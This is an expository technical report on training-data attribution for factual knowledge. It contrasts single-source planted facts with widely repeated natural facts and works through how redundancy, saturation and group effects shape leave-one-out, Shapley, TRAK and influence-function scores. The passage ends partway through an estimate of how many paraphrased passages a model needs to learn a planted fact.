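# Single-Source Planted Facts and Widely Repeated Natural Facts in Training-Data Attribution Tests

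## Planted facts, natural facts and how attribution is tested

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a model's training set contributed to a given output. An attribution method scores every training document for that output and ranks the documents by score. Developers use these rankings to find mislabelled or poisoned data and to debug wrong answers, and some researchers hope to use them to decide how much to pay data providers. Fact tracing is training-data attribution applied to a factual statement. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed the task and introduced the first quantitative benchmark for it.

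A planted fact (also called an injected fact) is one that researchers invent, so that no other source for it exists, and put into the training data. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a passage saying that the fortieth government of Mars is the Zorgon-Calidus government and that Mars underwent political reform under Zorgon's leadership. They resumed the training of partly trained language models and, in one version of the experiment, added the passage to a single batch. If a model then gives the words "Zorgon's leadership" a higher probability at the right place, it can only have learned this from that passage.

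The other fact is that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of ordinary pretraining knowledge, which dozens of differently worded articles may state alongside other people's birthplaces. It is a natural fact, one the model learned from text that nobody planted for a test.

A training document that states the fact is a supporting document, and the number of distinct supporting documents is the fact's redundancy, written m. Zorgon's reform has m = 1. The exact m for Curie's birthplace is unknown but certainly large. Many papers call a supporting document a "ground-truth proponent" or "true proponent", which can be confusing. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), defines a proponent as any training example that improves the model's result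 on the test case, whatever its text states, and an opponent as one that makes the result worse.

### Stating a fact and changing an output

Tests of fact tracing often merge the question of which training documents state a fact with the question of which ones changed what the model says. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution points to a training source that influenced the model to produce it. Corroboration does not depend on the model, and the source need not be in the training data. For example, a biography of Curie published after training ended corroborates the answer "Warsaw" but could not have contributed to it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction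 between "fact tracing" and "behavior tracing". This report uses "fact tracing" for both and specifies whether each result concerns stating the fact or influencing the output.

An article that gives Curie's birthplace may have had almost no effect on the model's answer if the model already answered correctly when training reached the article. Documents that never state a fact can also push a model toward it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, prompted an 8-billion-parameter model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. Their method, TrackStar, gave the top rank to a passage saying that he was born in Amsterdam. The passage doesn't mention his language, but it makes "Dutch" a good guess. Other influential passages seem only to raise the general probability of a common answer, such as "English"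 for any question about a language.

Retrieval scores measure how highly a method ranks the documents that state a fact, so researchers need a list of these supporting documents. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) divides 1 by the rank of the highest-placed supporting document for each fact and averages the results over facts. A fact whose highest-placed supporting document is fourth contributes 0.25. Definitions of recall vary. In the TrackStar experiments, it is the share of facts for which at least one supporting document ranks in the top ten. Yu and colleagues use Recall@N, the fraction of the N documents stating a fact that appear among the N top-ranked documents. These scores can differ widely when many documents state the same fact. With fifty supporting documents, a method that ranks one of them first and the other forty-nine below the top fifty has a perfect reciprocal rank and a Recall@N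 of 2%.

Influence is the change in a model's output that follows from a change in its training data, so measuring it requires an intervention. The leave-one-out effect is the change in output when researchers remove one document and retrain the model. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this as the conceptual gold standard, and adds that most applications concern groups of examples. In group removal, researchers delete a set of documents together and retrain once. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on applying attribution to larger corpora, treats the two as separate tests. Two training runs on the same data differ by chance, which can hide the effect of one document, so its leave-one-out test used 50 random seeds. For each seed, the experiment trained one model on the full data and 50 models on reduced data, one for each removable example. This took 2,550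 training runs of a small model, GPT-2, on 1,024 text sequences.

Nobody can retrain a large model to check every attribution, so researchers use tests that need less computation. Park and colleagues train models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the documents in its subset, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs (the linear datamodeling score). The TrackStar experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model used the "tail-patch" test, which takes one further training step on a top-ranked document, starting from the finished model, and records how much the probability of the correct answer rises. This is a reasonable proxy, but it measures the effect of training on a document again after training has finished, which for a well-known fact may be quite different from the effect of the first exposure. Some benchmarks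 now measure both retrieval and influence on the model; *DATE-LM* (2025), for example, evaluates factual attribution by retrieval and by removing documents and retraining.

### The attribution methods

Word search is the simplest approach. BM25, a standard text-search formula, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information from the model, so its ranking is the same whether or not the model has learned the fact.

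To measure representation similarity, researchers run the query and the document through the model, take a vector of internal activations for each, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Versions of the method differ in which layer and word positions the vectors come from.

Gradient methods are closer to the training process. The gradient of a text's loss gives, for each model parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a training step on a document also lowers the loss on a query when their gradients point in similar directions. The dot product of the two gradients measures this agreement. TracIn, the best-known gradient method, sums the dot products over checkpoints saved during training. Documents with large gradients would otherwise tend to rank high for every query, so many versions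 first scale each gradient to length one.

Influence functions add a correction for the rest of the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from a model trained on N documents and give one document z a small extra weight ε in the training objective:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

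Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. At ε = 0 the solution is the trained model, θ*. As ε grows from zero, the solution moves at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the query's loss gives the effect on the query, and writing it as a reduction in loss gives the influence of z on the query q:

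$$I(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

The left-hand factor is the query gradient, where q is a prompt together with its answer. The symbol ⊤ turns that column of numbers into a row so that the product comes out as a single score. On the right is the document gradient. Between them stands the inverse of H, the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Where the curvature is steep, the other training documents resist a change, and H⁻¹ shrinks the contribution of that direction; where it is shallow, H⁻¹ enlarges it. With H⁻¹ left out, the formula is a plain gradient dot product. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, and their score is then the change in loss instead of the reduction.)

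Adding one copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N and removing it to ε = −1/N, so the formula, a first-order approximation around the trained model, predicts effects of equal size and opposite sign. It also assumes that training reached a unique minimum. This is false for neural networks, because many parameter settings fit equally well and developers stop training before reaching any minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a better-behaved approximation, with a small constant added, and interpret the score as the model's response near its final parameters. They checked their estimates against that local response but left open how well it captures the training phenomena of interest.

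The other difficulty is size. For 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The named methods that recur in fact-tracing tests are mostly different ways around this:

- EK-FAC, the method of Grosse and colleagues, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature table from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, then refits the scale of each direction.
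- TRAK compresses every gradient by random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It differentiates the log-odds of the correct answer instead of the loss, and combines several trained models where these are available.
- TrackStar also projects gradients at random. It first rescales them with statistics that the training optimiser keeps anyway, reduces the weight of directions common to all queries of the same type, and scales each result to length one.

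All gradient methods suffer from saturation. When a model already predicts a fact with great confidence, its loss on the fact and the gradients of that loss are close to zero, which leaves little signal for ranking documents. Yu and colleagues show that the loss gradient for a word to which the model gives probability p equals the gradient of the word's negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − p, a factor of 0.01 when p = 0.99.

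### Why researchers plant facts

There is no list of the documents that support Curie's birthplace, so a person or a program would have to read the corpus to check a ranking. The TrackStar experiments used a second language model to judge whether web passages supported a fact. A hand check of 100 passages it accepted and 100 it rejected found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. Those error rates are tolerable for comparing methods but rather high for deciding whether a removal experiment has caught every source.

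Planting facts lets researchers know which training examples taught each one. In the recipe that Akyürek and colleagues call "novel fact injection", researchers find facts that a pretrained model cannot answer, write training examples that state them, and train the model on these until it can. It is not always clear whether a model "cannot answer", for example when it gives the right answer a 10% chance. The recipe also works on real facts, but with less certainty about which examples taught them. The model that Akyürek and colleagues used had already trained on all of Wikipedia, so it may still have had some trace of a fact that it failed to answer before the injection.

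Invented facts make cleaner tests than natural ones. Yu and colleagues added new symbols to the model's vocabulary to name made-up functions, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. Inventing facts also allows controls that are rare in natural text. The planted corpus in *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) includes "anti-documents", which stay on the topic of a supporting document but omit the fact needed for the answer, so a method that ranks them high is matching topics.

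### Planted does not mean single-source

Whether a fact is planted or natural doesn't determine how many documents state it. In the Mars and Curie examples, the planted fact has one source and the natural fact has many, but many other examples differ. Yu and colleagues write each planted fact into 1 to 50 documents. In the invented portion of the benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues, about 62 training examples support each queried fact. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) set the number during training. Every 1,000 steps, a control algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the planted knowledge and adjusted how often it would appear from then on.

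Natural facts can be rare, too. The real facts in the TrackStar experiments have an average of only 2.5 annotated supporting sentences each in a collection of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The count depends heavily on the collection searched. The researchers also counted passages in the model's web corpus that mention both entities in a fact, and some facts had more than ten thousand. But a passage can mention Curie and Warsaw without stating that she was born there.

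A comparison between planted and natural facts changes at least who wrote the sources and how many there are, and usually how the fact is repeated. An exact duplicate repeats a document word for word. A paraphrase states the same fact in other words, which is what Yu and colleagues mean by redundancy. Other documents only imply the fact.

Duplicates make it necessary to distinguish redundancy from exposure, where an exposure is one training pass over a supporting document. A single document that the model reads in 200 epochs (complete passes through the data) gives 200 exposures but still has m = 1. The Mars experiment separates the two quantities. In its "once" condition, the model trained on the passage a single time. In the "duplication" condition, it trained on the identical passage ten times, at intervals of 100 steps, which makes ten exposures to one distinct document. In the "paraphrase"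 condition, it trained on a reworded version each time, which makes ten exposures to ten documents. Exact copies still matter for a removal test, because deleting one file leaves the others in place.

Documents that imply a fact without stating it are harder to handle because lists of supporting documents seldom include them. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, which a model can learn from "Obama was born in Hawaii" or infer from "Obama was born in Honolulu". Park and colleagues describe a case that needs two documents. One says that the largest pyramid is in Giza and the other says that Giza is in Egypt, but neither counts as a supporting document for the question of which country has the largest pyramid. If researchers delete every listed document for that question, the pair stays in the training data and the retrained model may still answer correctly.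 Researchers can rule this out by using invented facts, as Akyürek and colleagues did when they linked made-up entities at random so that no fact follows from any other.

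## What theory predicts when many documents state the same fact

If researchers delete nearly all the documents that state a fact and retrain, one leftover source may be enough for the new model to answer correctly. The simplest mathematical model of redundancy assumes that one source is always enough. The trained model scores 1 (a right answer) if its training data contains at least one of the fact's m supporting documents, and 0 (a wrong answer) if it contains none. Real models learn less neatly, but under this assumption every attribution score has an exact value, so it is easy to see which scores depend on m and how steeply.

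### When one document is enough

The proofs come from *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026), a paper on choosing training data. It considers groups of interchangeable examples, and the learner incurs a fixed penalty ρ for each group with no member in the training set. Here each group is the set of documents that support one fact, and ρ is 1.

The output is 1 (a correct answer) when the training data contains at least one of the m documents that state the fact, and 0 otherwise. If m = 1, removing that document changes the output from 1 to 0, so its leave-one-out effect is 1. If m is 2 or more, removing any one document leaves the output at 1, so each document's leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. Removing all m documents together changes the output from 1 to 0 for any m.

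An attribution method that reproduced leave-one-out effects perfectly would fail to retrieve the sources of a fact stated in ten documents. It would score all ten at zero, the same as every unrelated document, so their order would be arbitrary. If only one document stated the fact (m = 1), the same method would rank that document first every time. A poor retrieval score on a redundant fact is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a method estimates influence badly.

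The toy model also predicts that incomplete removal, such as deleting nine of ten supporting documents, has no effect. Suppose a search finds each supporting document with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. It finds all ten sources of one fact about 60% of the time, and all fifty sources of another about 8% of the time. In the other cases, the retrained model still answers correctly, so the documents seem not to have mattered.

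Data Shapley avoids the zeros by averaging over random orderings of the training documents. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Data Shapley adds the documents one at a time in each order and credits each document with the resulting change in output. Only the first supporting document changes the output, because the answer is already right when the others are added. Each of the m supporting documents is equally likely to be first, so each has an average credit of 1/m. The general properties that Brandsæter and Glad (2020) list in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lead to the same result, because interchangeable players receive equal shares and the shares add up to the whole payout.

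Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, derive the same value and add a variant, the Banzhaf value, which averages a document's effect over all subsets of the other documents. A document makes a difference only in subsets that contain none of the other m − 1 sources. Each of those sources is missing from half of the subsets, so the average is (1/2)^(m − 1).

| In the toy model | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 1,000 |
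|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one document | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing all m documents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each document | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Banzhaf value of each document | 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |

At least small trained networks can behave this way. Brajovic and colleagues trained a small neural network on eight points in four clusters of three, two, two and one. Removing a whole cluster moved the decision boundary and caused errors at that cluster's location. Removing one point changed the boundary only when the point was the single member of its cluster, so the other seven points had a leave-one-out value of zero. The Shapley values, computed from all 256 subsets, were smaller for points in larger clusters.

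A fixed score per document cannot express this, because a document's value depends on which others are already included. Bai and Zhi show the effect on a synthetic dataset of ten classes, from which each selection rule could pick ten examples. Picking the ten with the highest estimated Shapley values covered 6.0 classes on average, while a rule that accounted for the examples already chosen covered 9.7. Someone who wants a varied list of sources for a model's answers would probably have the same problem.

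### Scores that shrink with repetition

Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values are ideals that hardly anyone computes for a language model. What do the practical methods do when m grows? TRAK is a convenient case because its formula is short. Each document d has a compressed gradient φ_d, and the query has one too, φ_q. Stack the document gradients as the rows of a matrix Φ. Leaving out a factor for the model's confidence, which comes later, the score in the version that Yu and colleagues use is

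$$\tau(d,q) = \phi_q^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\phi_d$$

The small constant λ, the ridge, keeps the matrix invertible. Now suppose that all m supporting documents have the same gradient g, with squared length s, that the query's gradient is also g, and that every other document's gradient is at right angles to it. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is a sum with one term φ_dφ_dᵀ for each document. When it multiplies g, each supporting document contributes g(gᵀg) = sg and the others contribute nothing, so

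$$(\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \lambda I)\,g = (ms + \lambda)\,g$$

The inverse therefore divides g by ms + λ, and each supporting document scores s/(ms + λ). With s = 1 and λ = 0.01, this is 0.990 for a single source, 0.0999 for each of ten and 0.001 for each of a thousand. When the ridge λ is small, the score is practically 1/m, which is each document's Shapley value in the toy model. Yu and colleagues set their ridge to a millionth of the average squared gradient length, so it hardly affects the scores in their tests. A plain gradient dot product omits the inverse matrix, so each supporting document scores s at any m. Repetition does not dilute these scores, but they add up to ms, so a thousand documents together get a thousand times the credit of one.

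Shrinkage alone does no harm to the ranking. All m documents have the same positive score and all unrelated documents have zero, so even at 0.001 the supporting documents come first. The trouble starts when unrelated documents do not score exactly zero. Documents share topics and phrasing with the query, and a random projection preserves dot products only approximately. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of unrelated documents scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01:

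- At m = 1 the supporting document stands 99 standard deviations above the noise.
- At m = 10 each supporting document is 10 standard deviations above it, which is still safe.
- At m = 50 the margin is 2 standard deviations. In a corpus of a million documents, about 23,000 unrelated ones score higher.
- At m = 1,000 the margin is a tenth of a standard deviation, and about 460,000 unrelated documents score higher.

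The noise need not shrink along with the signal. Part of a document's gradient comes from the fact and part from the document's own wording, and only the fact's part recurs in the other m − 1 documents. The matrix divides the fact's part by roughly m and leaves the wording's part unchanged. Yu and colleagues measured a steep fall in TRAK's recall between one and fifty documents per fact, but we can't conclude from the formula that shrinkage caused it.

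Real paraphrases do not have identical gradients, and this softens the effect. Let any two supporting documents have a gradient dot product of cs, where c is the cosine between them, and let the query have the same dot product b with each. The same algebra gives a score of

$$\frac{b}{s\,(1 + (m-1)\,c) + \lambda}$$

When c = 1, the documents are exact duplicates, and each of ten scores a tenth of what it would alone. When c = 0.1, each of ten scores about half of what it would alone, and each of a thousand scores about a hundredth. Dilution depends on how similar the gradients are as well as on how many documents state the fact. Near-identical planted documents made from a template should therefore dilute scores more than the same number of articles by different authors.

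TrackStar's last step complicates the prediction because it scales each result to length one. If every supporting document's gradient were exactly g, this rescaling would undo the shrinkage, since shrinking a vector does not change its direction. But when a gradient also reflects the document's wording, the part from the fact shrinks relative to the part from the wording, and rescaling does not restore their original proportions.

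### Saturation

Dilution comes from the other documents, saturation from the model's own confidence, and its factor of 1 − p has a short derivation. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, is −log p. The negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)], which compares the correct word with all the alternatives together. Their slopes with respect to p are

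$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[-\log p\right] = -\frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\left[-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right] = -\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{1-p} = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

so the first slope is the second multiplied by 1 − p. The parameters θ affect both losses only through p. By the chain rule each gradient is the slope multiplied by the gradient of p, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\;\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

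The log-odds and cross-entropy gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Yu and colleagues derive this through the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. They also show that the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and √2, so confidence cannot make it vanish. The cross-entropy gradient has a length of at most √2(1 − p), so it vanishes as p approaches 1. The bound on the log-odds gradient does not automatically carry over to the model's parameters, where the gradient could in principle be small for other reasons.

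The model's confidence on the query multiplies every document's score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. Within a document, the factor differs from word to word. If the model predicts the fact's key word at p = 0.99 and twenty unpredictable words, such as names and figures, at p = 0.1, the key word enters the document's gradient with a weight of 0.01 and the twenty others with 0.9 each, a total of 18. The part of the document that states the fact then contributes almost nothing to its score. TRAK differentiates the log-odds, which would avoid this, but its formula then multiplies each document's score by 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average probability of the document's words. This is meant to convert the score back to the cross-entropy loss, but it also brings back the confidence factor.

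Saturation depends on exposure, so it can affect a fact planted in a single document as well as a natural fact like Curie's birthplace, which a model has met in many articles. In the single-source setting of Yu and colleagues, the model reads each document 200 times. The experiments fix the number of training steps, so when fifty documents state the same fact, the model reads each one only four times and still sees the fact about 200 times. The final training loss was higher for facts with more documents, so by this measure the planted facts with only one document (m = 1) were the most saturated in the experiment.

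In the toy model, the first supporting document in a given run teaches the learner the fact, and later ones add nothing because the learner already answers correctly. The Shapley value of 1/m averages over all possible training orders, including those that did not occur. TracIn uses checkpoints from the actual run, so it could in principle give more credit to the early documents, but only if a checkpoint falls before the loss has dropped.

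### Training on random subsets

One way around saturation is to look at models that have not learned the fact. Datamodels, which Park and colleagues treat as a kind of oracle for attribution, do this by training many models, each on a random subset that keeps a fraction α of the data. The method then fits a linear function that predicts a model's output from which documents its subset included. Each document's score is its fitted weight.

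The procedure can learn which documents matter for a fact only if some training subsets lack the fact. If each subset keeps a fraction α of the corpus, any one supporting document is absent with probability 1 − α. In a large corpus these absences are nearly independent, so all m supporting documents are absent with probability of about (1 − α)^m. With half of the data kept, this is 1/2 for a single source and 1/1,024 for ten, so about one in a thousand models would be trained without a fact that has ten sources. At m = 20 the probability is about one in a million, and even the tens or hundreds of thousands of models that Park and colleagues say the method may need would most likely include none trained without the fact.

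Each document's weight shrinks as more documents state the same fact. In the toy model, where m documents state the fact and each is included with probability α, the average output with a given document present minus the average with it absent is (1 − α)^(m−1). At α = 0.5 this difference is the Banzhaf value, which is 1 for a single source and 1/512 for each of ten. The fitting step also penalises non-zero weights, because most documents have nothing to do with a given output. A penalty that removes noise will tend to remove a weight of 1/512 too.

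The same arithmetic applies to the linear datamodeling score, which also relies on random subsets. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half the data. If a fact has ten interchangeable sources, there is a 91% chance that every subset contains at least one of them. The models' outputs for that fact then differ only by training noise, which no attribution method could predict.

Smaller subsets are more likely to omit every source of a fact. At α = 0.1, all ten sources are missing from 35% of the subsets. Brajovic and colleagues kept as little as 3% of the data in their work on pruning datasets and trained 5,000 or 10,000 models. This was feasible because they had about 1,000 training examples per dataset, so each model learned from around thirty. A language model trained on 3% of its corpus would lack many other facts too, and its behaviour may not explain the full model's.

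TRAK borrows the idea at a smaller scale. It averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Park and colleagues say they use subsets, rather than the full data with different random seeds, to handle duplicated and redundant examples better. This may work through the confidence factor 1 − p, which TRAK computes in each model for all documents, including those the model never saw. If p is 0.99 when a model has seen at least one source of the fact and 0.01 when it has seen none, a model trained on all the data gives a factor of 0.01. Averaging over subsets with α = 0.5 raises the factor to 0.5 for a single source and 0.255 for a pair of duplicates, but only to 0.011 for ten sources. Subset averaging therefore works well for a single saturated document or a few copies, but poorly for a fact that appears everywhere. A large language model usually has only one full training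 run anyway.

### Facts that need several documents

The assumption that one document is enough is the weakest part of the toy model. Some of the facts Yu and colleagues planted are invented rules that send an object to one of two queues depending on a single property. After 200 training passes over one document per rule, the fine-tuned models answered 55% of new cases correctly, where guessing gives 50%. They reached 69% with three documents per rule and 96% with fifty. But on the other task, in which an invented function always returns the same value, the models were right 89% of the time with one document and every time with five or more.

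One way to amend the toy model is to add a threshold, so that the answer is right if the training data contains at least t supporting documents. The leave-one-out effect is still zero when m is larger than t, but when m equals t it is 1 for every document, because removing any one of them makes the answer wrong. Brandsæter and Glad give an example of such a threshold. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the majority label of the k closest training points, keeps its prediction when someone deletes l out of k + l identical points. With k = 5 and eight copies, deleting three does not change the prediction.

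If a model learns a fact only when at least t of its m supporting documents are present, each document's Shapley value is still 1/m, because each is equally likely to be the t-th one added in a random order. The other predictions become less extreme. With ten documents and t = 5, deleting any six removes the fact, so an imperfect search for them may be good enough. Random subsets also help more. At α = 0.5, an average of 386 in every 1,024 subsets contain too few of the ten documents for the model to learn the fact, compared with 1 in 1,024 when a single document suffices.

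Learning can also be gradual. Suppose each document independently has a 20% chance of conveying the fact, so a model trained on k of them answers correctly with probability 1 − 0.8^k. This probability is 0.2 with one document and 0.893 with ten. Removing one of the ten lowers it by 0.027, and removing five lowers it by 0.22. Whether anyone can measure the leave-one-out effect of 0.027 depends on how much the output varies between training runs. With 50 documents, the effect drops to about four in a million, which is too small to measure. Bai and Zhi find a similarly small but nonzero effect when the members of a group are only approximately alike. In their numerical check, an example had a value of 0.117 if its group had no other member in the training set and 0.004 if it had one. They prove that the second value goes to zero as the members become identical.

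The leave-one-out effect drops sharply to zero only in the special case where the documents are interchangeable and each is sufficient alone. For other facts, the effect still declines as the number of documents, m, grows once the model has learned the fact well, but the decline may begin only at a larger m. A planted fact with two or three sources can have fewer than the model needs to learn it well, so removing any one matters, while a natural fact with hundreds has far more than enough. Each document's influence might even rise with m at first, if the model needs several documents before it learns anything.

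### Why individual influences do not add up

Most attribution methods are additive, meaning that the score of a set of documents is the sum of the individual scores. Park and colleagues note that Shapley values and datamodels assume this explicitly, while influence functions imply it by using a first-order approximation. In the toy model with ten sources, the ten Shapley values add up to 1, which is the correct effect of removing all ten. They predict an effect of 0.9 for removing nine, but the true effect is zero. The ten leave-one-out effects add up to zero, although removing all ten sources has an effect of 1.

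Influence functions, like leave-one-out effects, understate the combined effect of many documents that state the same fact. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model is fitted to m identical documents whose gradient has length 1, with penalty λ = 0.01 and target output 1. The fitted model outputs m/(m + λ), which is 0.999 at m = 10. Removing one document lowers the output by 0.00011, and the influence formula gives a close estimate of 0.00010. The ten estimates add up to 0.001, but removing all ten documents lowers the output by 0.999, about a thousand times as much.

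The influence formula fails differently for a single source. Removing the only document lowers the output from 0.990 to 0, but the formula predicts a drop of 0.0098 because it extrapolates from a point where the document already fits almost perfectly. An older refinement divides the estimate by one minus the document's leverage, a measure of how much the fit depends on that document. This correction is exact for this linear model, and it multiplies the estimate by 101 at m = 1 but by only 1.11 at m = 10. Park and colleagues started from the refined formula but dropped the division for TRAK after finding that it had little effect on their estimates. One would expect the division to matter most for single-source facts.

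People knew about the group problem well before language models. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace influence analysis back to work on outliers in linear regression, which studied how much one bad data point could distort a fit. By the time of their survey, several studies had found that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects, and that the sum is generally a lower bound. Brandsæter and Glad explained why in 2020 using two duplicates, where removing one does nothing but removing both changes the model significantly.

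*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* proposes a correction. Let f be the loss on the query, N the number of training examples and u_i = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_i) the parameter shift that belongs to example i, with u_S the sum of the shifts over a group S. The estimated effect of removing the group is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} u_S \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S$$

where H_f is the curvature of the query's loss. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second is a sum over all pairs of documents in the group, and it is positive for pairs that shift the model in similar directions. For m duplicates the first term grows with m and the second with m². Suppose that for one document the terms are 0.02 and 0.001. For ten duplicates they are 0.2 and 0.1, so removing the group raises the loss by 0.3 where the simple sum predicts 0.2. If researchers add ten such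 documents instead, the first term changes sign and the second does not. The loss falls by 0.1 where the sum predicts 0.2. Simple addition thus underestimates the removal of near-duplicates and overestimates their addition.

In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, the corrected estimate predicted the results of retraining without a group much better than the first-order sum did. An earlier second-order method by Basu and colleagues had refined only the estimate of the parameter shift and did worse on non-linear models. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the new paper tested the correction only for selecting training data, where it beat the other methods on five of seven tasks. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the correction would predict the effect of removing a fact's sources from a language model's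 training data.

There is also reason to doubt that the correction would fix the redundant, saturated case, because it still estimates the parameter shift to first order, from gradients close to zero. In the ridge regression with ten duplicates, if f is half the squared error on the query, both terms are about one in a million, while the true increase in f after removing all ten is 0.5. The same problem appears in the paper's formula for binary logistic regression, where the pair term contains the product of the two documents' prediction errors. If the model gives both correct labels a probability of 0.99, that product is 0.0001.

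Brandsæter and Glad avoid the addition by treating whole subsets of the training data as the players in the Shapley calculation. In the toy model, a subset that holds every source of a fact gets the full value of 1 under both leave-one-out and Shapley, so redundancy inside it no longer matters. This is simple with a planted corpus because researchers know which documents they wrote about each fact. For Curie's birthplace, they would first have to find all the sources, and a subset that missed even one would have a leave-one-out effect of zero.

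## How many documents a model needs before it learns a planted fact

The toy model assumes that one document is enough to teach a fact. Designers of fact-tracing tests need to know how far this holds, because a test only works if the trained model can recall the fact. If a model trains on a planted document once among billions of others and can't answer a question about it, there is no correct answer to trace. Deleting the document would then have almost no effect, even if an attribution method ranked it first.

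### What one exposure does

The Mars experiment of Chang and colleagues (2024) was an early attempt to measure how many documents a model needs to learn a planted fact during real pretraining. It used 120 passages about invented entities. The model saw 40 of them once, 40 repeated word for word, and 40 repeated in paraphrase. Each passage had 15 unfinished sentences, and the model had to predict the last few words of each. Five were copied from the passage to test memorisation, five reworded those sentences, and five required the model to combine several statements.

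The models were OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. Their developers publish intermediate checkpoints and the order of the training data, so the researchers could resume pretraining after about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each insertion raised the log probability of the right words almost at once, and the gain then shrank as training continued on ordinary text. The gain was largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined statements. Identical insertions produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two had reached a similar level. The 7B model gained more per exposure than the 1B model. The checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the one pretrained on 170 billion.

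The share of the gain that survives falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last insertion. With every tenfold increase in steps, the 7B model at 500 billion tokens lost about a quarter of its gain on copied sentences after exact repetition, and about a fifth after paraphrases. Extending the line for exact repetition to zero gives a complete loss after roughly 10^11.02, or 105 billion, tokens. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" beyond which a fact's mentions are too far apart for the gains to add up, however long training lasts. The threshold is a long extrapolation, since the forgetting measurements cover only 1,500 steps, about 6 billion tokens. It also depends on the set-up, and the same calculation with a batch one-sixteenth the size gives about 3 billion tokens.

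The experiment measured the probabilities of answers but did not test what the models would write. This matters for attribution tests because an answer can become much more likely and still be improbable. A rise of 3 in log probability makes an answer about 20 times as likely, but an answer that started at one in 100,000 would still have a probability of only one in 5,000. Chang and colleagues showed that one exposure has a measurable effect, but not that it is enough for a model to learn the fact.

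### The frequency that made a fact answerable

Bordt and Pawelczyk's controlled insertion experiment addresses this question more directly, because it aimed to produce a model that could answer questions about the planted facts. They trained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, on 210 billion tokens. They took four texts from the fictional passages of Chang and colleagues and used GPT-4.1 nano to write 10,000 paraphrases of each. They tested the model with four questions per text, specific enough that a model that had not seen the texts would almost certainly fail them.

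The target for the average probability of the right answers rose linearly from 0 to 0.08 over training. At each check, the control algorithm doubled the number of inserted passages if the measured probability was more than 5% below the target and halved it if the probability was more than 5% above. This caused spikes, so from step 19,000 the researchers limited how much the number could change at a time. The final probability was 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly without any examples in the prompt.

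The insertions came to 26 million tokens, 0.012% of the training data. Dividing by four texts, Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that the model needs about 0.003% of its training data to acquire the knowledge in one text robustly. "Robustly" seems generous for a model that fails three questions in four. A share of the data is also hard to picture, but we can convert it into passages:

- 26 million tokens divided by four texts is 6.5 million tokens per text.
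- The Mars passage that Chang and colleagues print has about 360 words, and its printed paraphrase about 240. At roughly 1.4 tokens per word, that is about 500 and 340 tokens.
- 6.5 million divided by 500 is 13,000 passages, and divided by 340 it is about 19,000.

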